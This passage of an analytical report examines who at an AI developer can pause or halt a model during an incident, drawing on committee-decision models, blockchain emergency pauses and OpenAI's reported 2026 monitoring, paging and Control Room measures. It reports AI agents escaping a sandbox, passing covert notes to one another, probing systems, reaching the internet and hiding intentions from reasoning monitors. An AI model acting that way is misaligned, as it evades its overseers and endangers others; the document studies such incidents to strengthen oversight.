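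Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, found a similar gap by a different method. They combined published frameworks, other company documents and legislation into a description of one imaginary AI developer. For each action that keeps its models under control, they asked who could take it and what information that person would receive. The public record was fairly detailed on monitoring, access controls and code review, but it mentioned a power to pause or restrict a model and did not identify who held it.

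They also noticed that the documents identified someone who could expand a model's deployment, by allowing temporary use before an audit, but nobody who could reduce it. If a real company worked like this, staff would know whom to ask to give a model more access, but would have to find out who could take access away.

Carlucci and colleagues don't claim that any real company lacks such a person, and they accept that other analysts might have listed different gaps. One of the four researchers works at SaferAI, so the two studies aren't entirely independent. Both support the conclusion that outsiders usually can't tell from published documents who has the authority to halt a model.

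### Why authority over launches is not enough

A model stays out of public use until somebody approves its launch, so if the committee can't agree or members are away, the company loses some revenue but the public is no less safe. During an incident, the model is already running, so the same delay prolongs the harm.

On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI confirmed in November that it was holding the model back, and said it does this "when we need more time to meet our safety standards".

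OpenAI presented this as a company decision and did not attribute it to a particular person or committee. In the same post, it wrote that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee, so it is unclear whether the advisory group took part in this one. Under the Preparedness Framework, management would have made the decision unless the board stepped in, which makes management the most likely decision-maker. Outsiders can't be confident of this, because the announcement might have been the same if a board committee had privately insisted on a delay.

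The case shows that OpenAI will give up a planned release over safety concerns, which counts against the view that commercial pressure always overrides safety. It shows much less about how quickly OpenAI can stop a model, because the public didn't yet have this one and OpenAI could take days to decide. Blocking a release also leaves a model available inside the company, where staff may keep testing it. The research model behind most of the July attack was never meant for release, so there would have been no launch to block.

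Launch decisions also rest on evidence that staff prepare in advance. At OpenAI, they send the advisory group one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. During an incident, decision-makers may have only a few lines in a log and an engineer's guess about what they mean.

A committee that meets by appointment can't do much in an hour. Someone has to reach the members, explain the evidence to people who may never have seen an agent's logs, and wait while they discuss it. If a committee had agreed to meet at noon in San Francisco after the early-morning alert of July 19, responders would already have been stopping the runs when it met.

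When OpenAI disclosed the breach on July 21, it said it would go over the matter with the board's committee and the advisory group after completing its own review. Their members may have heard about the breach sooner, but the plan suggests that their role was more likely to examine how staff handled the incident than to run the response.

A committee can keep control over emergency stops by delegating them in advance. It could let any on-call responder end a test run or cut off a model's internal use without contacting anyone first, require the responder to tell the committee's chair within the hour, and reserve the decision about whether the work resumes. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the committee would give up ratification before the halt but retain monitoring afterwards.

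The document delegating authority to a responder has to specify which systems it covers. Permission to end a test run shouldn't let her withdraw a product that hospitals rely on, and if the document is vague, she may hesitate to do either. It also has to name a deputy for when she is asleep or on leave. The committee has to support her even when she is wrong. If she is reprimanded for stopping an expensive run over a false alarm, her colleagues will probably call a manager first next time, even if the document lets them act alone.

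### When staff and investors don't support the decision

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board governed the non-profit organisation that controlled the company and had the formal authority to dismiss him without the investors' consent, but it couldn't make its decision last.

Within three days of Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it had offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had supported the dismissal, also signed the letter. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

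Aghion and Tirole's model only partly explains this. In the model, a subordinate gets his way because he knows something his superior doesn't, whereas OpenAI's employees got their way because they could leave together and had jobs available elsewhere. The board could still appoint anyone it liked to run the company, but that person might have had almost no staff.

The dispute was about a chief executive, so it is only indirect evidence about stopping a model. Whether a board's authority is real depends partly on the size of the halt. Ending one test run takes a few engineers, and most of the staff may never hear of it. Withdrawing the company's main product for six months would threaten the income of employees and investors, and the board could expect the kind of resistance it met in 2023. A cloud company that hosts the model might also have a say.

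OpenAI has since strengthened its board's formal position. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors the company's restructuring, lists the main provisions. Only the non-profit can appoint the directors of the company that now runs the business, and it can also remove them. Those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security, and the Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk. OpenAI's European subsidiary has its own board, which oversees the same kinds of risk under European rules.

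These provisions would make it harder for investors to argue that the committee had exceeded its powers. They wouldn't stop employees from leaving, and the committee would still depend on OpenAI's engineers to carry out a halt. Someone assessing the arrangement could ask whether the committee has ever ordered a delay or halt that management opposed, and how long staff took to comply.

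## How many people should have to agree to a stop

A committee that lets one responder end a run alone can stop it faster, but loses the second opinion that might have caught her mistake. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often reviewers are wrong, how long they take to answer, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. A developer can roughly estimate all three before an incident.

### One approval or all of them

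In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Sah and Stiglitz compared two ways of organising people who sometimes misjudge projects. In what they called a polyarchy, any one unit can approve a project, so one firm may approve a project that another has rejected. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if the lower bureau passes it up and the higher bureau approves it. They had whole economies in mind but thought the analysis also applied inside large companies.

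In the 1985 version of Sah and Stiglitz's model, two units each approve a given project with probability $p$. In a polyarchy, the project goes ahead if either unit approves it, which has probability $1-(1-p)^2$. In a hierarchy, both must approve it, which has probability $p^2$. The probability is higher in the polyarchy by $2p(1-p)$, whether the project is good or bad, so a polyarchy rejects fewer good projects and accepts more bad ones. If the units never made mistakes, the two arrangements would perform identically.

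For an emergency, the "project" is the stop. A good project stops a real emergency, and a bad one stops a harmless run (a false stop). Suppose a reviewer recognises a real emergency with probability $p_1$ and wrongly stops a harmless run with probability $p_2$. Let $\alpha$ be the share of signals that are real, $M$ the cost of missing an emergency and $F$ the cost of a false stop. With two reviewers, letting either of them stop the run is cheaper than requiring both to agree if

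$\alpha M p_1(1-p_1) > (1-\alpha) F p_2(1-p_2)$

If reviewers recognise 60% of emergencies and wrongly stop 5% of harmless runs, and 2% of signals are real, the condition holds when a missed emergency does at least about ten times as much harm as a false stop.

If anyone can stop a run, everyone must agree for it to continue. A company that requires three signatures for a stop is guarding against unnecessary interruptions, but not against continuing a run that should stop.

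### Five reviewers

The differences grow with more people. In a hypothetical company, five reviewers judge each signal independently, with the same 60% and 5% rates as before. Of every 1,000 signals, 20 are real.

| Who must agree to a stop | Emergencies caught | Harmless signals that cause a stop | Missed emergencies per 1,000 signals | False stops per 1,000 signals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Any one | 99.0% | 22.6% | 0.2 | 222 |
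| Any two | 91.3% | 2.3% | 1.7 | 22 |
| Any three (a majority) | 68.3% | 0.12% | 6.3 | 1 |
| All five | 7.8% | Almost none | 18.4 | Almost none |

If five reviewers each independently have a 60% chance of recognising an emergency, the chance that all five recognise it is $0.6^5$, or 7.8%, and the chance that all five overlook it is $0.4^5$, or about 1%. Requiring all five to agree to a stop would therefore catch far fewer emergencies than relying on one reviewer.

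Letting any one reviewer stop a run catches about 6.1 more emergencies per 1,000 signals than majority rule does, but it also causes about 221 more false stops. It does less harm overall if a missed emergency is more than about 36 times as harmful as a false stop. That threshold assumes that 2% of signals are real, and it would fall to about 7 if 10% were.

A company that compared only those two rules would overlook requiring any two reviewers to agree, which does the least harm of the four rules whenever a missed emergency is between about 5 and 130 times as harmful as a false stop. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) also treats both the number of members who must agree and the size of the committee as choices.

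The table assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently, but in practice they read the same dashboards and have had much the same training. Suppose that all five share one judgement on half of all signals and judge independently on the rest. The any-one rule then catches 79.5% of emergencies, down from 99.0%. Majority rule catches 64.1% and wrongly stops 2.6% of harmless runs, about 22 times as many as before. The break-even figure stays at 36 in this simple model, but the choice of rule matters only half as much. If all five always think alike, every rule performs the same as a single reviewer, catching 60% of emergencies and wrongly stopping 5% of harmless runs.

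If OpenAI's responders dismissed the June 27 alert as a normal part of a hacking test, four more responders with the same expectation would probably have dismissed it too. Adding one person who studies how agents behave might have been more useful.

### Waiting for answers

Committees also take time. Sah and Stiglitz counted the hours that members spend on decisions among a committee's drawbacks.

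Suppose a stop needs approval from three people, each of whom takes 40 minutes on average to answer. Their response times follow an exponential distribution, so many answers come quickly and a few come very late. If the responder asks them in turn, she waits 120 minutes on average. If she asks all three at once, she waits 73 minutes on average, about 13 for the first answer (40 divided by three), 20 more for the second (40 divided by two) and 40 more for the last. Even then, she waits more than two hours about one time in seven.

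If only one of the three approvers has to agree, approval might come in 13 minutes, but the first person to answer may say no. If each approver recognises 60% of emergencies, the first yes takes about 25 minutes on average, and in 6% of emergencies nobody says yes. If all three must agree, only 22% of emergencies end in a stop. These estimates are too optimistic for a Sunday morning, when all three may be asleep.

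Asking everyone at once takes almost no extra effort and saves 47 minutes in this example. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a precedent called CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. According to a declassified CIA report, the time to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one hour in the system's first year. According to a 1979 description, CRITIC sent each message to all its recipients simultaneously and gave it priority over less urgent traffic. It's unclear how much either feature contributed to the early improvement.

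### Pausing before the facts are known

A responder often has to choose between pausing now and investigating while the system runs. Let $q$ be the probability that the system is doing harm that a pause would prevent, $h$ the harm per hour, $c$ the cost of each hour of pause, $R$ the cost of restarting, and $D$ the length of the pause in hours. Pausing is worthwhile if

$q > \dfrac{cD + R}{hD}$

For example, a two-hour pause might cost $50,000 an hour plus $100,000 to restart, or $200,000 in total. If the possible harm is $5 million an hour, the pause could prevent $10 million of it. The responder should pause if she thinks the chance of preventable harm is above 2%, so she could be right to pause even if she is 97% sure that the alarm is false.

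Once she has paused the system, the company must pay for the restart however long the pause lasts. Each further hour costs only $50,000, so she should keep the system paused as long as the chance of harm is above 1%. A company that demands stronger evidence to extend a pause than to begin one needs a reason other than these costs, such as a worry that pauses will drag on.

The estimate of harm is the least reliable part of this calculation. If the harm is $500,000 an hour, the responder needs to be 20% sure before she pauses, but nobody can tell at three in the morning which estimate is right. Managers can at least agree on rough figures for each system in advance.

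In this example a false stop costs $200,000, and missing an emergency costs 49 times as much, $9.8 million (the $10 million of harm minus the price of the pause). At that ratio, letting any one reviewer stop a run is less expensive than requiring a majority. Over 1,000 signals, mistakes would cost the company about $46 million if any one reviewer could stop a run, $62 million under majority rule and $21 million if any two had to agree.

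Those totals leave out the wait for the second reviewer. At $5 million an hour, the any-two rule loses its advantage if the second approval arrives more than about 16 minutes after the first. With the three approvers above, the second answer came 20 minutes after the first. A company could avoid the wait by letting the first reviewer stop the run and asking the second whether it should stay stopped.

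### One person stops the run, and others decide whether to extend

Hastings-Woodhouse proposed a rule for halting training runs in a hypothetical project in which the United States government takes over the development of AGI. Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could have a run halted immediately. The longer the halt lasted, the more senior the people who would have to approve it. She based her recommendations partly on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance.

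The staff member contacts a designated colleague, the only other person who must act to halt training. Within an hour, the staff member might have to send a written justification to the compliance and risk monitoring teams. If the teams find the threat credible, the matter goes to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. The board has the final say on whether to extend the halt or resume training.

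Senior staff take turns as the designated colleague, and whoever is on duty stays away from the model in case it has learned to manipulate people. This precaution is sensible, but it makes every halt depend on one person. If that colleague takes 40 minutes to answer the phone, the junior engineer has to wait despite having the authority to stop the run at once. A company could keep a deputy on duty, or give staff a control they can use directly.

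If a halt longer than an hour requires senior approval, the developer needs to decide what happens when nobody senior answers in time. Under a literal reading of the rule, the run would resume even if the manager had been asleep and never saw the request. It would be safer to continue the halt until someone has looked at the evidence. A default pause, under which activity stops unless someone shows that an alert is false, applies similar reasoning to the initial halt.

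Hastings-Woodhouse warns that an employee could sabotage the project while claiming to be worried about safety. She suggests an alternative in which staff could only request a pause, which the compliance or risk team would have to review quickly. She prefers to let staff call a halt immediately, which she considers more cautious because nobody can rule out an emergency that becomes irreversible within hours. She thinks requiring senior approval to continue a halt past an hour would limit what a saboteur could do. That limit would be weaker if the same person could call a new halt whenever the last one ended, so a second halt over the same evidence should require a second person's agreement.

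Practice in ordinary workplaces only partly supports the rule. Many construction and manufacturing firms have "stop work authority" programmes, which let employees refuse dangerous work without fear of punishment. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that in American law this authority protects a worker who refuses a task, but doesn't give her the right to halt everyone else's work.

### Would people stop too often?

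The most serious objection to letting one person act alone is that the group will act too often, even if nobody in it is selfish or biased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) make this argument in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider a group in which each member can take some action alone and all want what is best for everyone. Each member estimates the action's value and acts if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

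In their model, each estimate is the true value plus a random error from a normal distribution. If a stop would do net harm equal to one standard deviation of that error, a single reviewer would wrongly favour it about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one reviewer favours it rises to about 50% with four reviewers and about 58% with five. The 222 false stops in the earlier table have the same cause.

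Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should share their reasoning, or else require stronger evidence than they would if they were alone. In one version of their model, the right threshold rises from about half a standard deviation for two people to one standard deviation for four. That version assumes that good and bad actions are equally common and similar in size. It would be poor guidance for rare emergencies that do 49 times as much harm as a false stop, since each of five reviewers might hold back and leave an agent running.

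The curse also affects groups that require everyone's consent. When any member can block an action, Bostrom and colleagues point out, the member most pessimistic about it decides, and the group acts too rarely. If five people must all agree to a stop, the one least worried about the agent keeps it running. The objection therefore counts as much against requiring unanimity as against letting anyone act alone, since both give one person the last word. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, adds that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice to conform.

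Bostrom and colleagues also say that the problem is milder when people can undo the action, which is the best argument for keeping one person's stops short. In the earlier example, though, cutting a false stop from two hours to 15 minutes reduces its cost only from $200,000 to $112,500, because the company still pays $100,000 to restart. At 222 false stops per 1,000 signals, the 15-minute stops would cost about $25 million. If engineers could reduce the restart cost to $10,000, they would cost about $5 million. A developer that wants to let junior staff stop training runs might therefore benefit from making restarts cheaper first, for instance by saving checkpoints more often.

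Being able to restart a system easily won't help if an interruption would ruin a test that depends on timing, so one person acting alone should probably have authority to stop fewer systems running such tests.

### Nine days at Compound

There is little public data on how voting rules affect AI shutdowns. Blockchain projects provide some relevant evidence, because they record votes and payments publicly and many share authority by design. Compound is a lending service that runs as a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain. People who hold its token, COMP, vote on changes to those programs.

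According to OpenZeppelin, a security firm Compound hired after the incident, voting on a proposal opens after two days and lasts three, and an approved change takes effect two days later. The delay prevents anyone from rushing malicious code through, as Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* explains. It also gives users time to withdraw their money if they dislike a change.

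On September 29, 2021, a change to how Compound rewards its users took effect and began paying some of them far too much COMP. Token holders had approved the change by 729,781 votes to none. The developers said in The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021) that customers' deposits weren't at risk. But Robert Leshner, Compound's founder, wrote in a post quoted by NewsBTC that there were "no admin controls or community tools" to turn the payments off.

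A newsletter from Compound (2021) records what followed. Within hours, a member of the community proposed to suspend the rewards temporarily, but the proposal had to go through the seven-day procedure. It would also have broken other companies' services that collected COMP automatically. Some people voted against it because they cared more about keeping those services running than about the remaining money, according to the governance newsletter Tally. The proposal won by 1,045,810 votes to 162,221, but its author cancelled it on October 6 because of the damage to those services. A different fix took effect on October 8, nine days after the error began. (Blockworks puts it a day later.)

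The mandatory delay accounts for about seven of those nine days. Disagreement over the first proposal added perhaps one or two.

By mid-October, users had wrongly claimed about 363,000 COMP and returned 163,000. The other 200,000 were worth roughly $60 million. Tally says the faulty program held 280,000 COMP when the error began and kept receiving more, so at least 83,000 of the wrongly claimed tokens, worth about $25 million, must have arrived later. A stop on the first evening would probably have saved most of those later tokens. It might not have saved the tokens the program held at the start, since an early NewsBTC report mentions a single transaction of nearly $30 million.

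Leshner didn't think the incident discredited community control. He told Bloomberg that such projects needed better ways of introducing changes. He had a point, because the error came from a change that nobody had voted against. The voters may have relied on the same few people to read the code, and if so, more voters would not have helped. Tally focused more on the delay and pointed out that Aave, a competing project, had a small group that could bypass the usual process in an emergency.

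Compound also had an emergency power. A group of six, the Pause Guardian, can immediately suspend functions such as borrowing, but restoring them requires a vote by a much larger group. The Pause Guardian had no control over the payment of COMP, which was the part that failed. An AI developer would be in a similar position if its responders could withdraw a chatbot but not end a research job.

*When is a DAO Decentralized?* (2023), which assesses whether DAOs are free of central control, gave Compound five out of five for crisis management because no insider had special powers during the payout error. The lack of such powers also made the payments harder to stop.

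### Other blockchain emergencies

*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) compares 52 emergency interventions at blockchain projects. Fixed groups of people who held keys that could trigger a stop typically contained the problem in about 30 minutes. Appointed committees took 60 to 90 minutes, and votes took days to weeks.

The order matches the delay calculations, although the comparison is rough. Elem and Talmon chose cases with good records, and only nine involved committees and five involved votes. In at least two of those five, somebody had frozen the money before the vote, so those votes are better evidence about recovering funds than about stopping an attack. Key holders were quicker than committees but had a lower average containment success, at 38% compared with 54%. The committees may have benefited from a second opinion, or they may have had easier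 cases.

A 2025 attack on Balancer, a trading service, gives a closer comparison because it hit two versions of the same product. The attack succeeded against the older version, where the staff's power to pause trading had expired. Staff could still pause trading on the newer version, and they contained the loss. The versions may have differed in other ways, but Elem and Talmon attribute the difference in outcome to the pause.

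Elem and Talmon also argue that an emergency power, even if never used, makes users trust a project less because a few people can interfere with it. At an AI developer, researchers might hesitate to start a long experiment that any colleague could interrupt. Elem and Talmon accept that nobody can estimate this loss of trust with much confidence.

The power to stop does not guarantee a quick stop. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on blockchain finance, found that 87 of 183 victims had an emergency pause, but only 51 of them used it within 48 hours, and only one within the first hour. These times are not directly comparable to Elem and Talmon's 30 minutes, because *SoK* counted from the incident itself, while they counted from the first credible alert. Much of the difference may be the time it took anyone to notice the attack.

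## Alerts, on-call staff and pausing by default

To use an emergency pause within the first hour, an AI developer must decide in advance which alerts are urgent, who answers them, how long that person has, what happens if she can't decide, and how she can stop every copy of the work at once. These decisions depend on one another. For example, a 30-minute deadline is of little use if the responder then has to find a hundred jobs by hand.

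### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

On August 18, 2026, about a month after it stopped the ExploitGym runs, OpenAI published a rule that covers most of these questions. OpenAI describes a process that starts with small software detectors, which inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) the model produces. The detectors pass anything suspicious to larger and more expensive automated investigators, which check the model's reasoning and tool use for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

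In August, the monitoring was required for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. For Astra, which OpenAI thought might be capable of serious cyberattacks, the monitoring covered all tool use.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. If a monitored run needs 100 chips to produce the model's output, the monitors need about 20 more. The added compute is much less than 20% of the company's total. A spokesperson said the figure reflects internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

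OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a "critical security boundary", it gives the alert the highest priority and pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. They then have 30 minutes to investigate. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" that the alert is false.

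The two half-hours run one after the other, so up to an hour can pass between the monitor first detecting suspicious activity and the decision to pause. On July 19, responders began stopping runs five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. If the rule had applied, and the alert had counted as one of the most severe, they would have had to pause about five hours earlier.

OpenAI's technical report, published eight days later, adds that paged responders "have the option to end" an experiment. So they must pause it if they are unsure, but can choose whether to end it. This is sensible because a pause may preserve a run that took weeks to prepare, while ending it may not.

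### Who has to be convinced

Under OpenAI's rule, a responder needs a good reason to let a run continue, where she would otherwise need one to stop it. The change matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is in the first half-hour. In the earlier example of a two-hour pause, stopping was worthwhile if the chance of preventable harm was above 2%. A responder who lets a run continue only if she is nearly certain that the alert is false will make about the same choice without doing the calculation.

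The rule's effect depends on what counts as a false alert. The staff who advised against a stop on June 27 could attribute their alert to agents in a hacking test, but those agents really were moving through the network. The rule would have required a pause if "false" means that nothing unauthorised happened, but the staff could still have advised against one if an innocent-sounding explanation is enough. OpenAI could settle this by telling responders that an alert is false only if the activity did not happen or someone had authorised it in writing beforehand.

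It is also unclear what happens if the three teams disagree. The natural reading is that they must pause because they haven't conclusively determined anything, so one doubtful team is enough to require a pause. But a security engineer who thinks the alert is real may defer to the researcher who built the test, and each team may assume that another will start the pause. The simplest solution is to name one person on each shift who must order the pause when the half-hour is up.

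The August rule also fell short of a true default, because a person still had to order the pause. If nobody had answered a page, the model would have kept running. OpenAI said in the technical report that it was working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically if nobody answered "within a short period of time". It didn't specify the period or mention training runs.

Automatic termination would need its own safeguards. If a faulty monitor sent 50 false pages during a network outage, nobody could answer them and all 50 experiments would end. Pausing the experiments and saving their state would do less damage and protect the developer equally well in the meantime.

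### What OpenAI has put in place since August

The tool for stopping work has changed the most. By November OpenAI had deployed Control Room, its 35-second service, which OpenAI says connects every research job in which a model produces output. According to Raj, OpenAI built the stop into the systems that run the models because those systems have fewer and more uniform code paths than the research jobs.

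A responder can stop one runaway experiment with a single job identifier, but in July she would have needed to stop every job running a given test or model family. Control Room may allow this, since its records should contain the necessary information, but a responder needs to know before an emergency whether it takes one command or several hundred.

The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian-language report, adds that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside its Control Room system. These checks matter because, as late as July 29, the company found a checkpoint that its earlier shutdown had missed.

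Some stops no longer need a human decision. The Insider reports that a monitoring model accompanies the training of every frontier model and can order Control Room to stop a job. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Automation suits this case because a model in a sealed environment has no legitimate reason to be online, so a responder would have little to weigh.

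The table compares OpenAI's plans with what it had reported by late November.

| Part of the rule | August 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Required for training and evaluations with tools, from GPT-5.6 Sol upwards | In use on all frontier reinforcement learning and evaluations, and on employees' use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent |
| Tool for stopping research jobs | In development | In use, with a stated maximum of 35 seconds |
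| Automatic stop | Planned for evaluations if nobody answers a page | In use if a model in training reaches the internet; unclear for unanswered pages |
| Response if the stopping tool fails | Not described | All model output blocked in frontier research; extension to other research under way |
| List of behaviours that require escalation | Being drafted | Unclear whether finished |
| Decision rights over pauses and restarts | To be clarified | Unclear who holds them |

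OpenAI has made more visible progress on software than on authority. It may have settled the questions in the last two rows internally, and a company has reasons not to publish the names of people who can shut down its research. But those two rows address the failures of June and early July more directly than a faster switch does.

Everything in the table comes from OpenAI or from press reports of its announcements. CIOL points out that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often Control Room has ended a job or how many of those stops followed false alerts.

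The escape of September 20, in which a model in training contacted an outside chatbot, was an early test of the rule. A responder was reviewing the alert within 18 minutes, so if the alert was of the most severe kind, the deadline for a pause was less than an hour after the escape. California alleges that the run continued for two hours after detection. If so, the responders missed the deadline by about an hour and a half.

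The system may have given the alert a lower priority, or the responders may have believed they had more time. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports in its headline that the company's "kill switch failed". If so, the responders may have decided promptly but had no working control. Control Room is meant to solve that problem, but it wouldn't have helped if the responders hesitated. OpenAI could resolve the question by publishing when somebody first tried to stop the run.

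Companies that use AI agents but don't develop them also need a way to stop them. In August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued advice on emergency controls for agents. A customer usually can't access the model, but it can cut the agent's network connection and cancel its passwords, if someone knows which passwords the agent has.

### Signals that never become alerts

The half-hour for investigation starts only after the monitoring system detects something. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. With another half-hour for the responders, the run would have paused about an hour after the escape. But the replay doesn't show how the system would handle an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

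Part of the monitoring depends on a model's written reasoning. Fortune notes that research, including some at Anthropic, has found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions. If a model did learn to hide them, the monitors could still see its actions, but probably later than they would have seen a written plan.

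People also notice problems, as one internal team did in late May. On September 16, OpenAI introduced a process that lets any employee flag a suspected incident. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that senior safety and alignment leaders review these cases and decide whether to investigate further.

However, the process is designed for informing the public and is too slow for an emergency. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* lists deadlines of six business days for cases that are ready to disclose, 12 for those that need a minor investigation, and longer for complex ones. In July the agents breached Hugging Face less than six days after regaining internet access. An employee who sees an agent misbehaving needs a way to page the on-call team directly, with the same half-hour deadline as for an alert from a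 monitor.

False alarms are the opposite problem. Suppose a team receives ten of the most severe alerts a week and one in 50 is real. Of the 520 alerts a year, about ten are real and 510 are false. If the responders clear 80% of the false ones within 30 minutes, they will pause about 102 harmless runs a year, or two a week. If they clear only half, they will pause about 255. At $200,000 for each false stop, as in the earlier example, the difference is about $31 million a year.

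A developer can reduce that disruption without weakening the rule by helping responders clear false alerts faster. Raj reports that every research job involving agents must now have an approved safety case, a written argument that the job is safe enough to run. If the safety case lists what the agents may do, a responder can compare it with the alert in a few minutes. Requiring whoever starts a risky run to be reachable while it lasts would also help.

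Managers may prefer to raise the threshold for a severe alert, which also reduces pauses but catches fewer emergencies. To judge whether that has happened, an outsider would need the number of alerts raised at each level and the number that responders later found to be real.

### Choosing what triggers an alert

OpenAI is adding what it calls a misalignment escalation and response protocol to its existing plan for AI safety incidents. The protocol will give each kind of behaviour a severity level and a required response, and will specify which teams must take part. The behaviours include attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents, and circumvention of other companies' security. For reinforcement learning, OpenAI also plans thresholds that separate problems needing immediate containment from those that can wait until later in the run or the next one.

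Such a list is hard to write. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and applies them to ten documented cases. Under these criteria, five cases called for escalation, two called for a lower-level alert and three were discarded. The discarded cases included an alleged plot to make ricin and a case in which people had failed to pass on a credible warning.

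Gomez and colleagues also found four weaknesses in how existing laws define a reportable incident. The most relevant to halting a model is that a definition may require harm to have already occurred. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, and by then a halt may be useless. Gomez and colleagues prefer a short list of events that always require escalation, much as countries must report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization. OpenAI's planned triggers take this approach, since they concern what a model does, whether or not it has caused harm.

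The laws also tend to assess each incident separately, whereas European rules require banks to combine computer failures that share a cause. At OpenAI, the message board in May, the alert of June 27 and the compromise that responders found on July 5 all involved the same package store. If somebody had recorded the May observation as an alert, and each new alert about the store had automatically brought up the earlier ones, the July responders would have seen that agents had been using the store to communicate.

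Some thresholds are too vague to apply. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the EU AI Act's "serious harm to a person's health", which a developer can't readily measure in its own data. Responders could also struggle to apply OpenAI's "critical security boundary" at night unless they have a list of examples, such as a sealed test contacting any outside address.

The remaining weakness is in handling harm that happens all the time. If a company raised an alert whenever a model cheated in training, the alerts would never stop, but if it ignored cheating, it would miss the dangerous kind. Gomez and colleagues suggest doing what banks do, which is to expect some fraud and act when losses exceed a set limit. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model in the July attack, and found that unauthorised messages between agents and attempts to probe the surrounding systems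 had become more frequent during the run. An alert for a rising rate might have fired weeks before the breach, although OpenAI measured those rates with a monitor it had improved with hindsight.

Gomez and colleagues applied their own criteria to a few cases, so they can identify ways a rule fails but not how often it would fail. Their criteria are also meant for governments. A developer can be much more cautious, because a half-hour pause is less disruptive than an international response.

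### Who takes charge

An alert that pages three teams may bring together people who have never worked together. Fire services in the United States faced a larger version of this problem in the 1970s, when many agencies fought the same Californian wildfires under different chains of command. They developed the incident command system, which other emergency services later adopted. One person, the incident commander, is in charge of the response, and everyone else reports to a single supervisor. The first officer to arrive takes command and keeps it until she formally hands it over. At a large fire, separate sections take over operations, planning, logistics and finance.

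In *The Incident Command System*, Bigley and Roberts (2001) studied how a large Californian fire department with a strict hierarchy adapted to fires that change by the minute. They found that officers expanded or reset the structure as the fire changed and moved people between roles. Authority over particular decisions could also pass to whoever had the relevant expertise, even someone junior, while the formal chain of command stayed in place. Firefighters could improvise within limits because they had trained together and shared an understanding of what was happening.

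For an AI developer, the most useful part is probably the first few minutes. The on-call responder would be in command as soon as she answered the page, whichever team she belonged to, and could act before deciding whether the problem was a safety or cybersecurity incident. Later she could hand over command to a more senior colleague, confirming it in writing so that everyone knew who was in charge.

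Research on high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents, describes a similar shift of authority. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports observations of flight operations on American aircraft carriers. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to suspend flights on seeing a danger, without asking a superior. Officers might review the decision afterwards, but they didn't punish a sailor for being wrong.

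These studies describe good practice well but are weaker evidence that it works, because the researchers picked organisations that already performed well and had no comparable group that did things differently. The analogy with AI is also imperfect. A deck crew learns what normal looks like by launching and landing aircraft every day, whereas a responder at an AI developer may be seeing a kind of behaviour for the first time.

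Passing a decision to an expert also requires knowing which expert to ask. In the technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that recognising such incidents can take specialists in alignment, safety, security and post-training (the later stages of training, which shape much of a model's behaviour). On June 27, a security responder would have needed to know to tell an alignment researcher that agents were leaving notes for one another. An on-call list could include an alignment researcher on every shift, so that the responder wouldn't have to recognise the need for one.

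### When people don't use their authority

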